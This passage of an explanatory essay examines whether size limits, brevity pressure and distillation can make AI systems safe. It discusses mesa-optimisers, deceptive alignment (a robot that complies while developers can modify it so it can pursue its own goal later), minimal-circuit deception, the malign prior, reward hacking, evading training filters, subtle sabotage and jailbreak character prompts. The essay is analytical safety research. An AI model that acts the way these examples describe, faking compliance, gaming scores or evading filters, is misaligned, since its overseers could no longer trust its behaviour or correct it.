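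*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) used random sequences instead of facts, so the models had nothing to learn except the sequences themselves. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 704 bits. The researchers measured how many bits a trained model saved in encoding its training data, and they enlarged the data until this saving stopped growing. For models with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, the saving levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

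*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.78 bits per parameter from a similar test on small transformers, so capacity evidently depends a lot on the network's design and training. Morris and colleagues note that their figures are lower limits, because training may not find the best way to store the data. An AI that wrote the weights directly might store more data in them.

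These experiments used made-up data, but some evidence suggests that real facts behave similarly. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked language models 1,400 questions about facts they could not deduce, such as the year in which an obscure institution was founded. If the year could be any of about 500, storing it takes about 9 bits, however clever the model is. Across 100 models with published weights, Li found no detectable improvement over time in how many such facts a model of a given size could recall. Other research suggests that models of a given size have rapidly become better at reasoning.

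That contrast fits Drexler's expectation that learning ability will compress well and contingent facts will not. However, Li chose questions that cannot be answered by reasoning, and facts that a model could partly reconstruct from others would take up less room.

### The size of a plan

These figures can be used to estimate how much protection a size limit gives. A plan of 5,000 characters is roughly two pages of English. If a good compressor can store English at about 1 bit per character, the plan takes up about 5,000 bits. A learner with a billion 16-bit parameters takes up 16 billion bits, so the plan is about one part in three million of the whole. At 2 bits per parameter, 2,500 of the billion parameters could hold it.

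Assuming 1 bit per character favors the plan's author, because compressing text that far requires a good model of English, which a compact learner should not have. At 8 bits per character, with no compression, the plan would take up 40,000 bits, or one part in 400,000, which hardly changes the conclusion.

A size limit alone therefore cannot exclude a plan. To exclude a plan that takes 5,000 bits, the designer must set the limit within 5,000 bits of the shortest learner that passes the tests, and nobody can compute that learner's length. An honest competitor would likewise have to come within 5,000 bits of the dishonest learner's compression. A network stored at 16 bits per parameter is likely to waste far more than 5,000 bits. If Allen-Zhu and Li's rounding result carried over, 8 billion bits could be removed without losing any stored facts.

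The main reply builds on Drexler's premise that specific plans depend on contingent knowledge. The background knowledge a system needs to use a plan, starting with the meanings of the words, is far larger than the plan itself.

A rough lower estimate of the background might include 20,000 words at 100 bits each and 100,000 facts at 20 bits each, or 4 million bits in total. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. If a plan needed 1% of that, the background would take up to 140 million bits. Both estimates are guesses, but even the lower one is 800 times the size of the plan.

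| Size of the learner | Plan alone (5,000 bits) | Plan with 4 million bits of background |
|---|---|---|
| 16 billion bits (a billion 16-bit parameters) | 1 part in 3.2 million | 1 part in 4,000 |
| 100 million bits | 1 part in 20,000 | 1 part in 25 |
| 10 million bits | 1 part in 2,000 | 2 parts in 5 |

The reply is strong for a small learner. Nobody could hide 4 million bits of geography and vocabulary in a 10-million-bit program if an honest competitor could do the same job in 6 million. The reply is weaker for a learner the size of a modern neural network, where wasting 1% of the length would leave room for 160 million bits, more than the higher estimate. An imperfect optimiser would still have a stronger incentive to remove the background than the plan, because removing the background saves far more bits.

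A plan could arrive before its background, though, by referring to things that the system will learn later. It would be useless until then, and it would need some way to recognise those things, which would add to its length by an amount that is hard to estimate. But the background, which is the bulky part, would come from what developers teach the system after applying the size limit, so they could keep it out only by controlling what they teach.

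## Whether the shortest capable program is a safe one

Drexler treats a dangerous plan as extra material that makes a program longer. The main theoretical objection is that the dangerous part of a program may be what makes it short. A program that searches for good actions can be much shorter than a list of good actions. Developers who select for brevity may therefore get a system that searches, and the goal guiding its search may differ from theirs.

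### Why search saves space

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but doesn't search for anything, so it is not an optimiser, though the person who designed it was.

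The training process for a neural network is an optimiser, since it searches for parameters that give good scores. It might find a network that itself works by searching. Hubinger and colleagues call this kind of learned optimiser a mesa-optimiser. Developers choose the objective used in training, but they do not directly choose the learned optimiser's own objective, which is whatever the training process found that produced good scores.

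Suppose, for example, that a program receives a maze as input and has to output a route to the exit. At each junction the route goes left, right or straight on, so storing the route takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits per junction. A routine that tries paths until it reaches the exit might take 300 bytes, or 2,400 bits, however large the maze is.

| Task | Stored routes (bits) | Search routine (bits) |
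|---|---|---|
| One maze, 100 junctions on the route | 160 | 2,400 |
| One maze, 10,000 junctions | 16,000 | 2,400 |
| 1,000 mazes, 10,000 junctions each | 16 million | 2,400 |

For a single maze, the search routine becomes the shorter program once the maze has about 1,500 junctions. Hubinger and colleagues point out that with enough pressure for brevity, developers could get a program that solves every maze even if they tested it on only one.

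Compression does not always favour search. Simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, and a program for parity, the task from Shaw and colleagues' experiment, only has to flip one bit whenever it reads a 1. Search saves the most space when the details of a task vary enormously but one general method handles them all, as in chess and Go.

Hubinger and colleagues also give a toy model of why varied tasks favour search. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the number of candidate solutions. Suppose the training process can supply P bits in total and the tasks come in N kinds, each needing a completely different solution. Producing a program that can do x bits of its own searching costs f(x) of the P bits, and the rest is spread across the N kinds. Each kind of task then receives

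`(P − f(x)) / N + x`

bits. If P is 1,000 and f(x) is 20x, the most searching that the training process can afford to build in is 50 bits. With 10 kinds of task, a program that does no searching gets 100 bits per task, and one that does as much as possible gets 50. With 100 kinds, the figures are 10 and 50, so the searching program is better. These numbers are invented, and Hubinger and colleagues say that the model makes many questionable simplifications.

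Hubinger and colleagues suggest that building many narrow AI services, as Drexler recommends, might reduce the pressure towards learned optimisers. This helps Drexler's narrow services more than the compact learner, which is tested on tasks ranging from translation to spacecraft design. The compact learner is almost certain to be an optimiser, because their definition includes learning algorithms. Whether that is dangerous depends on the objective and on how much of the world the search covers. A search for a route through a maze, or for parameters that fit a lesson, affects nothing else.

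### Why the goal might be the wrong one

Suppose developers train a system to reach the door of a maze, and all the doors in training are red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then produce the same behaviour and score, so developers could not tell which objective the system had learned, however long they trained it in those mazes. The difference appears only in a maze with blue doors and red objects, where a system with the second objective would navigate just as skilfully to a red object instead of the door.

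Pressure for brevity can make a program more likely to have the wrong objective. Many objectives fit a given set of tests, and the shortest one is probably not the intended one. If the intended objective takes 500 bits to write down and a substitute that does equally well on the tests takes 50, the substitute will score better on Drexler's metric. Hubinger and colleagues compare this with evolution, which selects organisms for passing on their genes. Humans care about food and pain, which are closely tied to sensory input. To care directly about passing on genes, early humans would have needed an innate model of DNA, which would have taken much more information to specify.

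A capable system with the wrong objective might also pass tests deliberately. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment: the system works out what the training process rewards and complies for now, so that developers do not change its objective. In their example, the training process rewards a robot for reaching corner A of a small grid, but the robot's own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. The robot makes five runs, and its developers can modify it only after each of the first two. If it goes to B on the first run, they change its objective and it never reaches B again. If it goes to A on the first two runs, it keeps its objective and can go to B on the remaining three.

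They list three conditions for this behaviour:

1. The system has an objective that extends beyond the next modification.
2. It can model the fact that something is selecting it, and has some idea of what the selection rewards.
3. It expects the threat of modification to end.

In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), Evan Hubinger argues that for a complex enough task, the shortest successful program is unlikely to be aligned. There are many short, powerful optimisers with simple objectives, and most simple objectives are not the ones developers want. Some of these optimisers would do well on the tests because being selected would serve their objectives. Hubinger adds that the argument does not carry over straightforwardly to real machine learning, where developers adjust a network step by step and never search through all short programs. This caveat applies less to Drexler's procedure,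 which explicitly calls for the shortest program. The 2019 paper also offers theory and no experiments.

### Whether fast programs are safer

The searching program in the maze example is shorter than the one that stores the route, but slower, because it explores many dead ends. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect a penalty on length to favour learned optimisers and a penalty on running time to discourage them. A time penalty could also discourage deceptive systems, because they have to spend time checking whether they are still in training.

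In *Open question* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked whether selecting only for computational efficiency would be enough to avoid "daemons", by which he means goal-directed processes that do their task well only because that currently serves their goals. He poses the problem for boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates without loops. A loop in an ordinary program lets a few lines run a million times, but in a circuit each repetition needs its own gates. The smallest circuit for a task is therefore roughly the one that does the least computing.

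Christiano suspected that such a circuit would not contain a daemon. If a daemon reasons at length about whether to predict well and concludes that it should, a smaller circuit could skip the reasoning and have the conclusion built in, so it would never decide to stop predicting well.

It is less obvious that this shortcut makes a *program* shorter. Suppose a short program searches for actions that serve some simple goal, and derives "do well on the tests for now" while running. That derivation takes running time but no space in the program. Replacing the simple goal with the developers' own would mean writing their goal into the program, which might take more space than the original goal did.

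Christiano was also unsure how to prove his conjecture for circuits. There is no precise definition of a daemon, and the useful computation may be hard to separate from the rest. In an extreme case, cryptography could disguise the daemon so well that no efficient method could turn the circuit into a smaller one without the daemon. A proof would then have to show that the smaller circuit exists without showing how to build it. The cryptographic case is a stricter version of the embedded-plan objection to Drexler.

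#### Hubinger's construction

*Are minimal circuits deceptive?* reports research that Hubinger did at OpenAI with Christiano's guidance. He argues that the smallest circuit can be deceptive if the task requires it to learn. The construction goes as follows:

1. Take a set of tasks such as "classify this image according to this training data". Each has its own states, actions, rewards, starting states and rules for moving between states.
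2. Assume that the smallest circuit with an average score of at least B on these tasks works by learning. It searches for a good policy, or rule for choosing actions, and then runs it.
3. Assume that on at least one of the tasks, this search finds a deceptive policy.
4. Merge the tasks into one large task. Keep their states separate, so that no action leads from one original task to another, and begin each run by choosing an original task at random with equal probability.
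5. The expected score on the merged task is then the average score on the original ones. With scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on three tasks, both figures are 0.8. The smallest circuit that scores at least B on the merged task is therefore the learning circuit from step 2.
6. Count a circuit as deceptive if it behaves deceptively in at least one state. The learning circuit does so on the task from step 3, so the smallest circuit for the merged task is deceptive.

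The fastest way to search for policies need not find the fastest policy. So even if pressure for efficiency makes the outer circuit safe, the circuit may apply a different standard to the policies it finds. Hubinger calls this the problem of "forwarding the guarantee". He thinks this counterexample might fail if someone found a metric that made the outer circuit search only for minimal circuits.

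Readers of the post pointed out that the proof does not use any property of deception and would work for any feature a policy might have, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumptions in steps 2 and 3. One reader doubted step 2. People use machine learning to recognise images because they don't know how to write a program that does so directly, but such a program would be faster. The smallest circuit might likewise contain the results of the search without the search itself. Hubinger replied that storing answers takes more resources as tasks multiply, while a learning algorithm takes the same resources per task. For example, it is hard to see how any stored table could beat a general method for finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped curve. The reader agreed that a table would fail there, but still expected a collection of good shortcuts to beat general learning.

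This dispute hardly affects the compact learner. Developers ask for a system that learns, so step 2 is part of its specification and only step 3 remains in doubt. The construction is therefore a good reason not to assume that a small, safe learner makes safe specialists. Developers would have to apply their safety requirements to each specialist separately.

#### Choosing between the penalties

Hubinger and colleagues' reasoning implies that Drexler's score, which weights length much more heavily than computing, will favour search. The maze example shows why he can't simply reverse the weights. Suppose the search routine takes 100,000 steps to solve the maze with 10,000 junctions, while the stored route takes 10,000, and the score is

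`bits + b × steps`

with lower scores better. When b is 0.01, the search routine scores 3,400 and the stored route about 16,000. When b is 1, they score 102,400 and about 26,000, so the stored route wins. But the stored route is contingent knowledge, which the weight on length was meant to keep out.

Working out what the base objective requires takes time, so a time penalty may lead a system to use a quicker substitute for it. Hubinger and colleagues therefore call the penalty a "double-edged sword": it makes learned optimisers less likely, but those that do arise may be more likely to have the wrong objective. *Distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment*, a summary of a later piece by Hubinger, describes deceptive models as simpler but slower than genuinely aligned ones, but concludes that forcing models to use less computing would make them uncompetitive. It calls the piece's claims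 somewhat speculative.

### The malign prior argument

Christiano made a related argument in 2016 about the Solomonoff prior, the purest form of preference for short programs. This idealised prediction method gives every possible program a weight that halves with each extra bit of length. A 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit program about one in a million. To predict what comes next in some data, the method keeps the programs that reproduce the data so far and adds up the weights behind each possible continuation. A program's running time does not affect its weight.

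Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) sets out the argument in full. Some very short programs simulate universes. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules, can produce very complicated patterns, and Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes could specify a universe in which intelligent beings evolve. The program would also specify where in that universe to read its predictions. Beings there might work out that people elsewhere use the Solomonoff prior, arrange for that location to show accurate predictions, and then give a false one when somebody is about to make an important decision. The beings add nothing to the program's length, because the universe's rules produce them.

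Xu's analogy is a programming language in which every character of code must be written ten times, except for text inside quotation marks. One command runs quoted text as code in an ordinary language. The shortest way to write almost any long program is to use that command once and put everything else in quotation marks. If the restricted language had security features that the ordinary one lacked, the shortest programs would avoid them all.

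Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly and later turns harmful need not be longer than one that keeps predicting correctly, because the program does not contain the decision to turn harmful. The simulated beings reach that decision by reasoning, which adds to the program's running time but not to its length. He also estimates that describing an important decision made with the Solomonoff prior would take at least a million bytes, so the 1,000 bytes needed for a simulated universe would be a tiny fraction of any program that fitted the data.

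The argument remains disputed. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth (2025) says he used to reject it because the reasoning behind the prior's output seemed correct. If the prior gave weight to the possibility of being inside a simulation whose operators would interfere, then perhaps people should too, and the interference would not count as an attack. He has since partly changed his mind. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* expresses more basic doubts. In the discussion of that post, one concern is that the beings would need to understand the prior well enough to control its output, with much less computing than the prior itself uses. One reply is that algorithms for the same problem often differ enormously in efficiency, so this gap would not be unusual.

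The argument mostly doesn't apply directly to a compact learner, because the learner has to run on real machines. Even Drexler's light penalty on computing would rule out a program that simulates a universe. But the reasoning about length still applies on a smaller scale, because description length counts only a program's instructions, not what they generate when run. A very short learner could therefore still produce a complicated goal-directed process.

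### Replies from ignorance and bounded tasks

A compact learner starts with almost no knowledge of the world, so it presumably doesn't know that developers exist, that they are testing it or that testing will end. It would then not meet the second and third conditions for deceptive alignment. Hubinger and colleagues suggest limiting a system's access to information about how its developers select it. They warn, though, that a sufficiently advanced system might infer some of this from the kinds of task it receives, or from how well it suits them. Nobody knows whether a superhuman learner could infer this from only formal mathematics and a series of lessons.

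A compact learner's ignorance is also temporary. Hubinger and colleagues describe a cleaning robot whose real objective is to reduce the amount of stuff in existence. It wrongly believes that cleaning makes dirt disappear, so it cleans well until it learns otherwise. A compact learner could have a similar flaw. It might pass every test honestly before it has been taught anything, then behave very differently once it has learned enough about software or engineering to see what its objective implies. Lessons in improving AI systems are especially likely to supply the missing knowledge, because they explain how developers test and select those systems.

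Another reply concerns the first condition, that the learner's objective extends beyond the next modification. Drexler argues that not all goals lead to subgoals such as gaining resources, and that systems with bounded goals can together provide a comprehensive range of services. If a learner returns to a saved state after each lesson, it can't raise its test score by influencing later lessons. Hubinger and colleagues agree that it is unclear when training would favour long-range objectives, and think it most plausible when good performance requires planning across separate episodes. Developers can avoid many tests that require such planning, but perhaps not all of them when they are testing strategic planning.

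However, selecting for the shortest program can favor long-range goals even when nothing rewards them, because a goal without a time limit can be shorter to specify. For example, "make this number as large as possible" is shorter than "make this number as large as possible before the lesson ends". A time limit need not take many bits, but a program selected for brevity will have one only if the tests require it or the surrounding software imposes it. It would probably be safer for developers to impose the limit through the surrounding software.

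### Whether the argument counts the right things

The case against short programs relies partly on a counting argument: far more simple objectives are bad than good, so the system's objective is probably bad. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticised this kind of reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), observing that similar reasoning would predict that neural networks fail on new data, which they generally don't.

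Suppose a network has learned to label 1,000 pictures as cats or dogs and then sees 100 new ones. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to label the new pictures, all consistent with a perfect score on the old ones, and only one is entirely correct. If each were equally likely, the network would do no better than guessing. Trained networks do much better because training makes some ways of labelling far more likely than others. We can therefore learn little from the number of bad possibilities until we know how training determines which possibilities are likely.

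One answer is to count programs and give more weight to shorter ones. This fits the success of neural networks, since the rule that separates cats from dogs is much shorter than a list of arbitrary labels. Under this weighting, the likelihood of a good objective depends on how short it is compared with the bad ones, not just on how many bad ones there are.

Critics can also reply that training an ordinary neural network does not simply minimise program length. Drexler cannot use this reply, because his procedure is meant to minimise length. But the intended objective may be unusually short for a compact learner. If developers supply the score for each lesson as an input, the objective "improve the score for this lesson" only has to refer to that input. Hubinger and colleagues expect objectives closely tied to a system's inputs to be short, and here the same reasoning favours the intended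 objective.

This does not guarantee that the learner will adopt it. It also matters whether "the score" means performance on the lesson or the number that arrives at the input. Hubinger and colleagues give a similar example in which pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and developers reward a system for light. A system that values button presses will behave identically to one that values light, as long as nothing else can turn on the lamp. Developers could tell such systems apart by varying the tests, but only for the alternatives they think of. The objection therefore shows that selecting for short programs could produce a dangerous objective, but not that it probably would, and there are no experiments with compact learners that could settle the matter.

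### Simplifying a model by repeated self-distillation

Repeated self-distillation, which research_prime_space recommended as a way to remove complicated power-seeking, simplifies the model's function from inputs to outputs. It does not make the model shorter, at least as measured by parameter count, because each new model has the same design and number of parameters as the one whose predictions it learns from.

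The mathematical support comes from Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*. They studied the classical problem of fitting a curve to data while penalising complicated curves. The fitted predictions can be divided into components, each with a strength d, and every round of training multiplies a component by

`d / (c + d)`

where c is the size of the penalty. Strong components lose a little in each round and weak ones lose a lot. With a fixed penalty of 0.1, a component of strength 1 keeps 1/1.1, or 91%, of its size in each round, and one of strength 0.1 keeps half.

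| Rounds of self-distillation | Component of strength 1 | Component of strength 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the first trained model) | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 91% | 50% |
| 2 | 83% | 25% |
| 5 | 62% | 3% |
| 10 | 39% | 0.1% |

After five rounds, the strong component has grown twentyfold relative to the weak one, although both have shrunk. Mobahi and colleagues set a limit on the new model's error and recalculate the penalty c in each round to match it, which makes the process harder to solve exactly than with a fixed penalty. Eventually the target answers become so small that always predicting zero is within the error limit, and the solution collapses.

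research_prime_space describes the result as "the minimum complexity model that still does well on the test set", but nothing in the procedure guarantees good performance. According to Mobahi and colleagues, a few rounds can help by removing patterns that the first model picked up from noise, while further rounds make the model too simple and its performance worse. Developers would have to test the model after each round and decide when to stop. Drexler's procedure already has a pass mark for this purpose. Mobahi and colleagues also ran experiments on deep networks that were consistent with their explanation, but their proofs cover curve fitting, and they did not study goals or power-seeking.

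It is far from clear that power-seeking would be a weak component. In the curve-fitting theory, a component's strength depends on the training inputs and on how the penalty measures complexity, not on whether the behaviour is harmful. A commenter on the proposal objected that power-seeking helps with a broad range of tasks. If so, it could be more like a strong, general pattern than a fine detail, and simplification would tend to preserve it. A rare but useful skill might disappear first. If the power-seeking had strength 1 and the skill 0.1, five rounds of distillation would leave 62% of the power-seeking and 3% of the skill.

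Participants also discussed prompts that persuade a chatbot to play a character without its usual restrictions. One proposed self-distilling a chatbot on ordinary prompts to see whether it became more resistant. The reply was that obeying such a prompt is the simplest behaviour, because the chatbot is just following its instructions. Refusing requires an exception, which simplification could weaken.

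The same reply gives one case where the method might work. Developers could train a language model on a large dataset, train it further to be deceptive or power-seeking, and then self-distil it on the original dataset. The resulting model would probably lose the added behaviour. But if the altered model behaves normally on the original data, its predictions there contain little or no sign of that behaviour, so a new model trained on them might not learn it even without any pressure for simplicity.

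## Training a smaller or weaker model on a capable one's outputs

In most of the later proposals, developers train a student model on the untrusted model's outputs rather than asking an AI to design a compact system. AI companies already use the same methods to make cheaper models. This training does not favor compactness, so any gain in safety has to come from the choice of student and the outputs it learns from.

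### How a student learns from its teacher

A classifier gives each possible answer a raw score, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

`probability of answer i = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σ exp(sⱼ / T)`

Here sᵢ is the score of answer i, the sum runs over all the answers, and T is the temperature. Suppose the teacher gives three answers the scores 2, 1 and 0:

| Answer | Teacher's score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
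|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| B | 1 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| C | 0 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

The student's scores go through the same formula at the same temperature. Training then reduces the cross-entropy between the two sets of probabilities,

`loss = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ`

where p stands for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's. The loss is lowest when they are equal. If the student's scores are 2, 0 and 0, its probabilities at T = 2 are 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. Training pushes each score in proportion to pᵢ − qᵢ, so it raises the score for B and lowers the scores for A and C. With nothing but the correct label, A, it would have raised A and lowered B and C equally. The student therefore learns from the teacher that B is a more reasonable mistake than C.

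Developers can train the student on both the teacher's softened probabilities and the true labels. The effect of the softened probabilities on training shrinks roughly with the square of the temperature (T), so it is about 400 times weaker at a temperature of 20 than at 1. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* recommends multiplying that part of the loss by T² to compensate, and giving the true labels considerably less weight. The best temperature depends on the student's size. In the handwritten-digit experiments, all temperatures above 8 worked about equally well for students with at least 300 units in each layer, but temperatures from 2.5 to 4 worked best for a student with only 30.

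Developers could in principle train a student to match the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every token, meaning each word or piece of a word. In practice they more often train it on text sampled from the teacher. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) gives two reasons: companies often keep their models' probabilities private, and different families of models divide text into different tokens. Usually, the teacher writes out its reasoning and an answer to each problem, and developers throw away the solutions with wrong answers and train the student to make every token of the remaining ones more likely.

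This recipe trains the student only in situations that the teacher gets into. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it has no training in how to recover, and its errors can build up. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster play excellent moves from positions that a novice will rarely reach.

On-policy distillation avoids the problem by having the student write its own attempts, which the teacher then grades token by token. The penalty for each token is

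`log (student's probability) − log (teacher's probability)`

If both models give a token a probability of 0.5, the penalty is zero. If the student gives it 0.5 and the teacher 0.01, the penalty is log 50, or about 3.9. In one of the company's examples, a student treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The heaviest penalties fell on words that began a wrong line of reasoning. The wrong final answer got no penalty because it was entirely predictable from the preceding text.

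The two methods differ in what developers can inspect for safety. When the student trains on text sampled from the teacher, developers can read and filter that text before training. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to it, which would be much harder to check.

*Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that the on-policy penalty puts little direct pressure on the student to copy teacher behaviours that the student never tries. This may be an advantage, because the teacher's bad habits might not transfer, but useful skills might not transfer either.

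### What limits the student

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained language models with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters to find out how good a student developers can expect. They measured quality by the loss in predicting ordinary text, where lower is better, and fitted a formula:

`student's loss = teacher's loss + g × (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ`

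N is the number of parameters in the student and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The factor g depends on how the teacher's loss compares with the loss the student would reach by ordinary training, and the other letters are constants. The formula fits the results to within about 1%. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss.

With enough data or compute, ordinary training always performs as well as distillation. Distillation is more efficient only below a threshold of data or compute that rises with the student's size, and only if the teacher already exists or has other uses. Developers with a capable but untrusted model already have a teacher.

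A better teacher can also produce a worse student, an effect known as the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues prove that this occurs in a simple mathematical model. In an invented example, the target has four parts, each of strength 1, and the student can represent only the first two. The teacher and student are each limited to a total strength of 1.41 (the square root of the sum of the squares of the parts' strengths).

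| | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher represents two parts, at strength 1 each | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Teacher represents four parts, at strength 0.71 each | 0.59 | 1.47 |

The second teacher is far better, but the two parts that the student can copy are weaker in it because they had to make room for two parts that the student can't copy.

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, measured the effect on mathematics problems. They trained students of several sizes on solutions from a teacher with 72 billion parameters or one with 3 billion, and averaged the scores on five tests:

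| Student's parameters | Score with the 72-billion teacher | Score with the 3-billion teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3 billion | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 42.3 |

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes such results to solutions that are too long, too complex or too different in style for a small student model to learn from.

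These scores are weaker evidence than they look. When Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated the experiment and also tested the students before distillation, they found that distillation had made the students worse in most cases. The original comparison also kept only the problems that both teachers had solved, which removed much of the stronger teacher's advantage. Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose reasoning tasks with more to learn, used every correct solution from each teacher, and kept the students smaller than their teachers. Among the tasks where distillation helped in this fairer test, signs of a capacity gap appeared in 8 of 11 when the teachers differed in size, but in only 2 of 10 when they differed in the length of their reasoning. When one teacher was much better than the other, its students did better or about as well. Most of these results come from single training runs with small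 test sets, so the counts are rough. The capacity gap is probably a real problem for very small students, but not a general reason to avoid a strong teacher.

### Distilling to remove misalignment

The scheme that Ryan Greenblatt describes for Redwood Research starts from a powerful model that developers suspect of serious misalignment. He has in mind a model that could automate a substantial part of the work inside an AI company. Developers would proceed as follows:

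1. They choose a weaker student that they are confident is not seriously misaligned. It could be the base model from which they made the powerful one.
2. They choose tasks on which the powerful model shows the skills they want to keep, and collect its trajectories, possibly in huge numbers.
3. They filter out trajectories that contain bad behaviour, using cheap AI checks first and human judgement for some of the rest.
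4. They train the student to imitate the trajectories that remain.
5. They repeat the process with different choices, provided they have some way to tell whether it is working.

Greenblatt's main example is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Suppose a model could become capable only by training on tasks where it often reward hacked, and this led it to scheme, or secretly work against its developers. Developers might train the model to stop reward hacking on one set of tasks. The model might still be a schemer, but its trajectories on those tasks would contain little or no reward hacking. A student trained on those trajectories would lack the experience that led to the scheming.

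Greenblatt gives two reasons why developers could filter these trajectories even though they could not filter the original training. First, a trajectory that partly cheats can still teach a model something useful, so removing all such trajectories from the original training might reduce the model's ability too much. Second, reinforcement learning would reward the model for any cheating that got past the filter, and so train it to evade the filter. Imitation has no such feedback, so a less reliable filter may be good enough.

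#### Why copying might be cheap

Greenblatt expects distillation to take little compute mainly when it copies the results of reinforcement learning, especially back into the original base model. He is much less sure about copying pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. He doesn't know whether distilling from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could produce an equally good base model with a fifth of the compute.

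Thinking Machines Lab gives a likely reason why copying the results of reinforcement learning takes so little compute, which Greenblatt's post does not explain. In reinforcement learning, a model might write 1,000 tokens and receive one grade, which doesn't show where it went wrong. A teacher model can give feedback on all 1,000 tokens. The company cites results for Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba. One model scored 55.0% on a set of competition mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning raised this to 67.6% and took 17,920 hours of processor time, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 hours. The 1,800 hours presumably exclude training the teacher, but the developers Greenblatt describes would already have used that compute.

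The saving may be much smaller for the kind of distillation he proposes. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that raising a similar student from 60% to 70% by imitating sampled text would take about 2 million problems and roughly as much compute as reinforcement learning. On-policy distillation achieved the same gain with about 77,000 problems. The lab extrapolated its estimate from training on 400,000 problems. Its student also had only a quarter of the teacher's parameters, so copying a model's skills back into its own base model could be a lot easier. Still, the estimate suggests that developers may have to choose between the method that uses the least compute and the one whose data they can most easily filter.

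Starting from the original base model may also help because a model seems to learn more from a teacher that reasons like it. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) gave a base model two teachers with broadly similar test scores. The model learned more from the teacher they had expected to reason more like it, a larger base model that had received only reinforcement learning. In other experiments, teachers passed on more after extra reinforcement learning, which suggests that skills learned this way transfer well. However, the teacher's feedback became less reliable later in long attempts, so savings on mathematics problems may not carry over to tasks that take thousands of steps.

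#### Why the student need not be small

Greenblatt wants to keep the teacher's ability, so his student can be as large as the teacher, which also largely avoids the capacity gap. But a student that large has room for any plan or disposition the teacher had, so this approach gives up the protection Drexler sought from a size limit. The protection has to come from the data instead, because the student should acquire only what it can learn from the selected trajectories.

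This makes it important that the trajectories record what the teacher was doing. Some future models may reason largely in internal numbers that people can't read, which researchers call "neuralese". Greenblatt thinks distillation would still be possible from the readable inputs and outputs, but perhaps much less efficient, because the student would have to learn the hidden reasoning for itself.

#### One agent or many

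Greenblatt also has a "more speculative hope". A base model predicts text, and many different agents could have written the same trajectories. After distillation, the student might behave like a random choice among those possible agents, even if the teacher was a single agent with consistent aims.

Training a student to imitate a range of possible agents could be safer than relying on a single one, even if all of them were scheming, because they would follow different strategies and some would be bad enough for developers to notice. If a randomly chosen agent has a 2% chance of giving itself away on a task, the chance that at least one does so over 200 independent tasks is about 98%. A single competent schemer might never do so. The imitated agents would also have no direct control over the student's internal workings, so they might be unable to resist further training. Developers could then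 train the student to imitate people or a weaker, trustworthy model, and restore its skills afterward with a small amount of reinforcement learning.

The hope could fail in two ways. The student might learn to predict the teacher so exactly that it reproduces the teacher's behaviour in new situations, including a rare harmful strategy. The final reinforcement learning might also bring the scheming back, because the most capable behaviour the student can imitate is the scheming teacher's. Greenblatt suggests putting one label before the teacher's trajectories and another before the trustworthy ones, then using only the trustworthy label during reinforcement learning. He thinks researchers could test some of this.

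### Three ways the scheme can fail

Greenblatt lists three reasons why a student might keep the teacher's bad dispositions even though it has gained the skills.

The filter might miss bad trajectories. A scheming teacher could sabotage some of its work too subtly for anyone to notice, or write text that has a harmful effect on the student. Developers might also be unable to avoid the riskiest tasks. If they want the student to be good at alignment research, for example, they may need trajectories of the teacher doing alignment research, where sabotage would be especially hard to recognise.

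The student might also pick up the teacher's traits undetected, even if every trajectory it trains on is harmless. The exact choice of words and steps contains a lot of information about the model that produced them, and training may reproduce those choices most easily by rebuilding something close to the teacher's internal structure.

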